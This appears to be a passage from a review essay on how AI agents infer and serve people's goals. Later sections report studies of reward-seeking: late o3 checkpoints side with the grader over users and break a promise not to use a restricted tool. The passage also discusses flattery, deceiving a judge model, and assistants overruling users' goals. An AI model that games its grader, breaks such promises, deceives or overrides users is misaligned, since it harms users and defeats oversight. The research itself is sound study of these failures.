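The researchers first trained networks only to judge whether the dominant could see the food, giving them the correct answers during training. Networks given allocentric input were more than 90 per cent accurate after four passes through the training examples, while those given egocentric input had reached about 83 per cent after twenty. The judgement depends on where the dominant and the food are relative to each other, which an overhead view shows directly.

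The result was different when agents also had to walk to the food and learn by trial and error. Only those with both egocentric vision and egocentric movements, such as "forward" and "left", did well. They fetched the food in 93 per cent of the cases where they should have and left it alone in 99 per cent of the rest. Such an agent can learn to move forward when food is straight ahead, whereas one that sees from above must first work out which way it is facing. The food was always in view at the start, and a map might have been more useful if the agents had needed to search for longer.

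The agents' networks also contained information that did not affect their behaviour. In three of the four combinations of vision and movement, the researchers could reliably tell from the trained network whether the dominant saw the food, but the agents performed well with only one combination. Some agents were therefore like the 14-month-olds who noticed what a woman was reaching for but did not use this to choose a toy for her.

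These results are about how an agent receives spatial information, and they don't show whether it should represent goals as its own or as someone else's. The subordinate only has to learn which food will lose it points and never has to infer what the dominant wants, so an effect-only representation is enough, whichever view of the room it has.

### Choosing the card that someone else finds funny

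Language models reliably prefer some answers to others, so researchers can test whether they project these preferences onto others. Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, used a party game in which players complete a sentence with the card they think a judge will find funniest. GPT-4o was the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 was the player. They tested the player on 147 choices between two cards on which the models consistently disagreed. A player that followed its own preferences would almost always be wrong, while one that guessed at random would be right half the time.

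| What the player had to go on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Asked which card it found funnier itself | 0.7% |
| Asked which card the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| Also told that the judge was GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| Also shown the judge's past choices | 72.8% |
| Also shown the judge's reasons for them | 82.3% |

When the player was only asked to think about the judge, it still scored well below chance, so it was still mostly choosing the cards it liked itself. Giving it evidence about the judge changed this. The language model therefore projected its own preferences mainly when it had little evidence about the judge, whereas the 14-month-olds who offered crackers to a woman who liked broccoli had already seen her enjoy the broccoli, so they apparently projected despite the evidence. Projecting is often sensible for a language model, because language models tend to agree about which cards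 are funny, but Winter and Lakhany had deliberately removed the cases in which the player and the judge agreed.

The player may have improved partly by learning to pick the card it would not have chosen itself, since the past choices also came from cases in which the models disagreed. Adding a second judge with the same preferences as the player would show whether it did this, and would also test whether it could track each judge's preferences separately.

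### Making use of the evidence

A model can also fail to learn from another agent's behaviour without projecting anything onto that agent. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely. As the share of actions shown rose from 10 to 100 per cent, GPT-5.4 improved from 47 to 79 per cent correct and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 67 to 97, while GPT-4o stayed at about 44. A conventional program, which counts how many of the steps needed for each goal have already happened, improved from 45 to 99 per cent.

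GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is less impressive than it looks, because the model named almost five goals when it had seen few actions. Its later improvement is real, since it usually named only one goal by the end.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied on general knowledge about such problems and did not revise its view as evidence came in. It would then resemble an observer in the kitchen whose prior is so strong that no number of steps could shift it. But an observer with a reasonable prior would produce similar scores if it could not work out what each goal required. GPT-4o's explanations suggest that both problems contributed, because they often included a relevant fact that its scores did not reflect. The models also had to give their scores before explaining them, which may have hurt the performance of some.

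Doing well in a game does not show that a model has understood its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested models in repeated rounds of hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. After training to predict an opponent's moves, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, predicted more accurately when told the opponent's type and setup than when it had to infer them from earlier rounds. A frontier model was also better at using information about an opponent's beliefs than at inferring those beliefs.

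### What people leave out of a request

People who ask for help usually state only part of their goal, so the helper has to infer the rest. How well language models do this depends a good deal on the prompt. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), models had to work out what a partner meant by indirect instructions. GPT-4o recognised the partner's intention about as often as human participants did when its prompt included worked examples of the reasoning, but less often with another prompt. Gemma-3-27B did worse than the participants with both prompts.

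*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studied requests that leave something out because the person is mistaken about the situation. In one example, someone asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the checking account, and the person has to pay overdraft fees. In the experiment, models received the true situation, the situation as the person imagined it, the person's plan, and some of the person's goals, and had to name the remaining goals.

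With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found 44 to 75 per cent of the hidden goals across five kinds of planning problem, and Gemma-4-26B found 30 to 49 per cent. Qwen named all the hidden goals and no false ones in only 15 to 56 per cent of cases, and Gemma in 8 to 32 per cent. The models received a description of the person's beliefs, but a real assistant would have to infer those as well as the goals.

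None of the models asked the person a question unless the researchers told them to. This is weak evidence that they tend not to ask, because the prompt requested an answer. Gemma found exactly the right hidden goals in 18 per cent of block-stacking problems, which rose to 55 per cent when it could question another language model that played the person and had access to all the goals. Qwen gained little overall and did worse on some problems, partly because it added goals the person did not have. The model playing the person was also unreliable, sometimes listing every goal outright and sometimes making false statements.

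*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) went further by testing models on requests from users who did not know everything their goal required. For example, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out might ask for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a module that does only what the user asked will charge customers twice. As in the experiment with the long and short tools, the helper has to keep the user's further goal in mind as well as the request.

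Each of the 64 tasks had five requirements that a model could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them. The completion rates of eight frontier models were 53 (GPT-5.6-Sol) to 67 percentage points lower with this instruction than with a full specification. Telling the models the consequences of their mistakes and giving them up to four attempts in all did not close the gap.

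That drop is too large to blame entirely on poor goal inference. A full specification also saves the model from having to search the records, where even a model that understood the user perfectly could miss a fact. Liu and colleagues also compared models told to treat the instruction as complete with models told to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. The share of requirements met was 16 to 34 points higher in the second group. This comparison is better evidence that taking people literally is part of the problem, because it changed how the models treated the request. Most of the remaining failures came from overlooking or misusing evidence. Some models fixed only the case the user had complained about and missed the rule behind it.

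### How much depends on the observer

All these tests assume there is a fact about what the other agent's goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. On their view, such a measurement shows how well an observer's model fits the system. In their example, a mouse heads for some cheese in a maze. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path is compatible with all three. An observer has to decide how finely to distinguish possible goals before calculating anything. If the maze contains no cheese, even wandering at random is optimal for the goal of getting cheese, because no path leads to any.

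Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from each network's internal weights which task it had learned. They did no better than chance. Different networks can achieve the same thing in different ways, so there may be no common trace of a goal to find. But they examined only the networks' fixed weights, and a goal might be easier to detect in a network's activity while it is working. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for information about the goal in a language model's activity before and after the model reasons. It also checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same when a maze changes without becoming harder.

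Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the probability of 0.8 for tea depends on the observer's choices, including the decision to consider only tea and coffee. But some attributions are still better than others. An observer who expects coffee will predict this woman's behavior less accurately than one who expects tea, and she can tell them which is right. For a helper, finer distinctions matter only when they would change what it should do. For example, the helper needs to know whether she wants tea or just something hot only if the tea has run out.

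## How artificial agents can be made to serve another's goal

An artificial agent that has worked out what a person wants still needs a reason to help. Designers can supply one by including the person's reward in the agent's *utility*, the quantity it tries to maximise. In the simplest version,

utility = own reward + *w* × other's reward

where the weight *w* represents how much the agent cares about the other. If *w* is positive, the agent gains when the other gains, so it tends to help. If *w* is zero the agent is indifferent, and if *w* is negative it tends to hinder. The agent can represent the other's goal in the same way in all three cases.

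*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used a version in which the agent's own reward is just the cost of its actions. Suppose the woman reaching for a stick values it at 10 and has a 30 per cent chance of getting it by herself. Handing her the stick and hiding it each cost the observer 2.

| Observer's action | Her expected reward | Utility if *w* = 0.5 | Utility if *w* = 0 | Utility if *w* = −1 |
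|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the stick | 10 | 3 | −2 | −12 |
| Does nothing | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Hides the stick | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Handing over the stick raises her expected reward by 7, so it is worth the effort only if *w* is more than 2/7, or about 0.29. Hiding the stick is worthwhile only if *w* is below −2/3. An observer with a weight in between does nothing, whether the weight is positive or negative. The formula also doesn't correct a mistake about her goal. If the observer wrongly thinks she wants the cup, a larger weight only makes it put more effort into bringing her the cup.

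Ullman and colleagues tested whether people recognise helping in this way. They showed 20 adults short videos of a small agent and a large one in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and, in some videos, move a boulder out of the way. A model that used inverse planning to infer whether the large agent was helping correlated 0.86 with people's judgements, compared with 0.67 for a model that relied on ten visual cues such as distance and movement. The cue-based model usually detected that the large agent had a social goal, but often failed to distinguish helping from hindering.

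In one case, the small agent had almost reached the flower when the large one nudged it a step closer. People saw this as help, but the inverse-planning model did not classify it as help because the push made too little difference to be worth the effort. Ullman and colleagues note that people also help others pursue goals that are probably out of reach. The formula therefore does not cover everything that people count as helping.

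### A machine that does not know its own reward

In an *assistance game*, a machine has no rewards of its own that it might put ahead of the person's. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from a problem with copying goals. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". A robot that copied the goal in this form would keep the coffee, just as a child who had picked up the goal "get the pencil" would keep the pencil. They instead gave the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, and had it find out what that reward is.

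The game goes like this:

1. Chance determines the starting situation and a quantity θ, which describes what the person finds rewarding. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. The person and the robot both see the current situation, and each chooses an action.
3. The actions produce a reward that depends on θ and counts equally for both players. Each player sees what the other did.
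4. The situation changes, and they choose again.

Because the person and the robot have the same reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody programs them to.

In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that the robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely, and that θ is really 0.52. If the person were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one item of each kind, worth 1. But a robot that assumed she was choosing as if she were alone would then estimate θ at about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead made one of each, she would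 lose 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that interpreted this as a sign of near-indifference would make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

Someone with a robot assistant should sometimes act differently than she would alone, to show the robot what she wants, and the robot should allow for this. Simple inverse planning has difficulty with this because it treats her actions only as attempts to complete the task.

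Because the game has only one person and θ never changes, the robot would do equally well if it represented θ as a fact about which outcomes are worth bringing about, without attributing it to anyone. So although the robot seems to have an other-centred representation, since it treats the person's actions as evidence about what is good for *her*, it does not need one. It would need to keep track of whose goal is whose if it worked for two people with competing goals, an extension that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention but do not develop.

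### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, following a plan that the assistant cannot see. The person and the assistant together gain a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point for each mistake.

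With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues adapted this design from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level.

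They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when it was confident. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With a simulated person, who completed about 90 per cent of the house in every condition, the results were:

| Assistant | Building actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
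|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

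The comparison is a little unfair to the imitating assistant, which learned from only nine sessions of the expert's help. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test the full version of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people's ratings of a model's responses determine its rewards. But the result shows that an assistant can be useful while it is still very unsure of the goal. For example, it can dig the foundations once the person has marked the outline, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

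The assistant's success also depended on a realistic model of the person. Simulated people who only tried to maximise their reward finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. The best assistants trained with simulated people who combined planning with habits copied from real players.

To make learning easier for the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. This could happen even if the assistant accurately represented the house she wants, because it would get no reward for the blocks she placed.

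### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant can sometimes help a person without knowing her goal. In the shared kitchen, it could open both cupboards, which helps the woman whether she wants tea or coffee. Researchers describe this as increasing her *empowerment*, a measure of how much influence her actions have on what happens next. If all her actions lead to the same result, her empowerment is zero. If she has eight actions and each reliably leads to a different result, her empowerment is three bits, the amount of information needed to pick one of eight possibilities.

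*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models that help people write code. When the next few words of a program are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues took existing programs and used a language model to find the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to suggest only that continuation.

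Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model that made suggestions of limited length. Seventy-eight per cent said they preferred the empowering assistant. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), which were about half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. Brevity is probably not the whole explanation, because the method outperformed assistants trained to make short suggestions in tests where another language model played the programmer.

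All the programs were solutions to competition problems, and such solutions contain a lot of standard code. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary programming may be harder to predict. Their assistant also relies on assumptions about goals, though it does not infer the goals of any particular person. A line of code is predictable because most people who had written the preceding lines would want it next.

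Empowerment is least useful at the end of a task. An assistant whose only goal is to keep the woman's options open has no reason to pour the tea, because she could then no longer use that cup for coffee. It may also preserve options that she will never use. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) derives a mathematical link between an agent's empowerment and its average performance across many goals, but the proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. People's goals are not distributed this way, and a good average does not ensure that someone will get the particular thing she wants.

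An assistant that gives its user more options may also leave another person with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that empowered its user disempowered a bystander. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and did not change significantly in the others. The bystander earned more reward overall, but the user earned less.

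*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective for whole populations, which combines people's power in a way meant to be fair to each of them. It considers the goals that people might have, because their actual goals change and are hard to identify. The machine would still need to know how people with each possible goal would behave. It would also have to track which person has which options, as an observer does when representing a cup as graspable for Jane.

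### Treating another's situation as one's own

Some researchers try to make agents care about others by having them judge another's situation as if it were their own. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiment on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who fell in. The agent moves around a grid, and its task rewards it only for reaching a target quickly. If it walks into a vat, it is stuck there for the rest of the episode, so it learns from experience that being in a vat is bad. It applies this lesson to anyone else it sees in a vat, which gives it an internal reward for getting them out. A separate penalty discourages it from breaking things.

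In a layout where the rescue required a detour, an agent without these additions never saved the trapped person, while the full version saved them in 99.8 per cent of episodes. In a simple layout with nobody to rescue, the full version left 99 per cent of the vats intact, so it had not just learned to smash vats regardless of whether anyone needed rescuing.

The agent was projecting its own dislike of vats onto the person inside. This works because nobody in this small world wants to be in a vat. It would fail if the person were playing hide-and-seek, because the agent would smash their hiding place.

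Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes a more ambitious version, in which an AI system tries to maximise the rewards of everyone it knows about. It estimates those rewards by assuming that others' rewards and behaviour resemble its own. This assumption is a reasonable starting point when one human thinks about another, but it is much riskier for a machine, which has never felt hunger or tiredness.

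Hewson also mentions a form of altruism that Carauleanu and colleagues base on *self-other overlap*. This means training a network to have similar internal activity when it processes a situation involving itself and a matching one involving someone else. An agent that processes another's loss much as it does its own should be less inclined to cause that loss.

Complete overlap, however, would erase the information that a helper needs. If a network represented G(eat broccoli, self) and G(eat broccoli, her) identically, it could encode that somebody wants broccoli but not who. Its goal would be agent-neutral, and it could not serve two people who want opposite things.

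Representations of self and other can overlap only in part. A network could use the same code for the value of getting what one wants, and separate codes for who wants what. The macaque's anterior cingulate gyrus seems to contain neurons of roughly both kinds. Whether overlap training is safe for an assistant therefore depends on which representations it brings together. Researchers could test this by giving the trained network two users who want opposite things, neither of which matches the network's own preference.

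### Caring about a partner in the prisoner's dilemma

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, keep self and other separate and combine them only when the agent chooses what to do. Their framework, *active inference*, describes agents as acting to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In their basic model this is simply the expected payoff with its sign reversed, so the agent in effect maximises

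(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

where λ runs from 0 (complete selfishness) to 1 (concern only for the partner). Two such agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

In a single round, how much concern an agent needs in order to cooperate depends on what its partner does. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore defect against a cooperator but cooperate with a defector. An agent with λ = 0.5 would cooperate with both, so a selfish partner could get 5 points in every round by defecting.

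In the simulations, agents kept cooperating when both cared enough about each other, but a selfish partner could exploit a caring agent. Learning to predict the partner did not make agents cooperate if they did not care about the partner (λ = 0). Planning further ahead made agents much more cooperative with a partner that reciprocated, but slightly less cooperative when they expected little reciprocity.

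Albarracin and colleagues use "egocentric" for evaluating an action by one's own payoff and "allocentric" for evaluating it by the partner's. These terms describe what an agent values. Even an agent with λ = 0 has a separate model of its partner, so it can be egocentric in this sense without having an egocentric representation of the partner. The agents read their partner's payoffs from a table, so the experiment shows what valuing the partner's payoff adds once an agent knows it. The experiment does not test whether an agent that values its partner's payoff would work it out correctly.

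### Pointing out what someone has missed

A helper may share someone's goal but know more about how to reach it. *Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy et al., 2021) gives the example of two hunters in a forest. The younger one sees a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When the older one points at it, the younger one realises that their prey has passed that way. He had already seen the stick, so he learns from the gesture only that it matters.

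In one model of pointing, the helper uses the hunter's beliefs to predict what he will do with and without the gesture. She then uses her own, more accurate beliefs to judge how well each action would turn out for him. The value of pointing is the difference between these two expected outcomes. In a simulated monster hunt, a helper improved the hunter's performance even when she could only mark things he had already observed. This advantage disappeared when the task was too easy or too hard.

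Jiang and colleagues call this *Smithian* helping, after Adam Smith's idea that we sympathise with people by imagining ourselves, with our own knowledge, in their place. Psychologists also call it paternalistic helping. In one study that Jiang and colleagues describe, a child preferred chocolate to fruit snacks but would get sick from it. Most of the children who were asked for chocolate offered the fruit snacks instead.

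An assistant that does this may be correcting someone's beliefs or overruling their goals. If the child doesn't know that the chocolate will make them sick, offering fruit corrects a belief, as does handing over the long tool when someone reaches for the short one. If the child knows and wants the chocolate anyway, offering fruit overrules a goal. When a shopkeeper carelessly asks an assistant to retry every payment, the assistant serves the shopkeeper by preventing customers from being charged twice, but an assistant that refuses to order a cake because its user would be healthier without it is serving its own view of what is good for her.

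Jiang and colleagues' formula would permit both, because the helper judges outcomes by her own utility as well as her own beliefs. They require her utility to match the other person's physical well-being, but this would not protect someone who knowingly prefers the cake. Most assistants would do better to combine their own knowledge of the situation with the user's goals. Pointing also leaves the decision to the user, which matters because an assistant can easily mistake an unusual goal for a false belief.

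### Serving someone as a means to something else

Any method that improves an assistant's model of what people want also makes it better at manipulating them. Ward (2025) writes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a better *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states to others, may help AI agents cooperate with people but may also help them deceive and exploit people. An assistant that knows its user wants to be thought clever can help her improve an essay or tell her that it is already brilliant. If the assistant's reward depends on her rating, flattery may work just as well and take less effort.

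An assistant's success at serving people is weak evidence that it values their goals, because it may be serving them to get something else. Assistants still should not know less about people's goals, since that would make them no kinder and much less useful.

During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually automated, scores what a language model does. When the grader rewards what users want, a model trying to serve users and one trying to please the grader behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each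 copy adopts the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

Giving users the opposite preference is essential because a model that learned only what the grader liked might attribute the same preference to users. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

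They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader against users and developers more than earlier ones did. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little.

A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise:

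| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually did whatever it believed the grader wanted, even when this meant being more honest than the leaders wished. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading about honesty made the early version more honest in general, but this would not explain why the gap between the columns is so much larger for the late version. The tests mainly covered coding tasks, and a model that had received safety training might behave differently.

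A model that sides with the grader against users has to keep track of which preference belongs to whom, so the behaviour of the late version of o3 is hard to explain as a failure to represent whose goal is whose. The stick experiment followed a similar logic, but rewards did not change how often chimpanzees and infants helped, whereas o3's beliefs about reward had a very large effect on the late version's behaviour.

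Assistance games may not fully remove the incentive to deceive. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that they do, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's true goal and not on her feedback. In Minecraft, a program can calculate that reward by comparing the house with the plan. For conversations, they suggest that a second language model that knows the person's task could judge whether the assistant has completed it. The assistant could then still gain reward by deceiving the second model, even though it would gain nothing by deceiving the user.

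### Advice from evolution

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that studying how biological agents evolved could help make AI more human-like. He describes a series of species leading to humans, in which minds organised action in qualitatively different and increasingly complex ways. Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he describes the basic kind of agent as a feedback control system that pursues a goal, decides how best to do so in the current situation, and monitors whether its behaviour is working.

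The animal evidence is not strong enough to justify building artificial agents in this order, with the ability to pursue and monitor their own goals first and joint goals and roles added later. Researchers still disagree about whether chimpanzees share goals with their partners. Monkeys show stronger signs of representing a partner's task than children do, which is hard to explain if that ability belongs to a later stage. Grey parrots are only distantly related to humans but also help their neighbours, so helping may have evolved in more than one way.

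Even a reliable history of how human agency evolved would not show that machines have to develop it the same way. Language models have already gone through some of the same steps in a different order. They first learn to predict text, and developers then train them to pursue goals. A feature that evolved because chimpanzees compete for fruit may have no use in an AI assistant, which doesn't need food.

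Basing designs on individual experiments is also a problem. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* points out that the best way to solve one task may be quite different from the best way to solve many tasks reasonably well. An agent built around the explanation of why a chimpanzee releases a chain might do that very well but be poor at helping with other tasks.

The animal research is more useful to engineers as a guide to testing. It shows how often an animal can look helpful because of a habit, a noise or an interest in the apparatus, and which control conditions expose this. Developers can run the same controls thousands of times on identical copies of an artificial agent. They can also change what each copy believes about who will reward it, which researchers have not found a way to do with chimpanzees.
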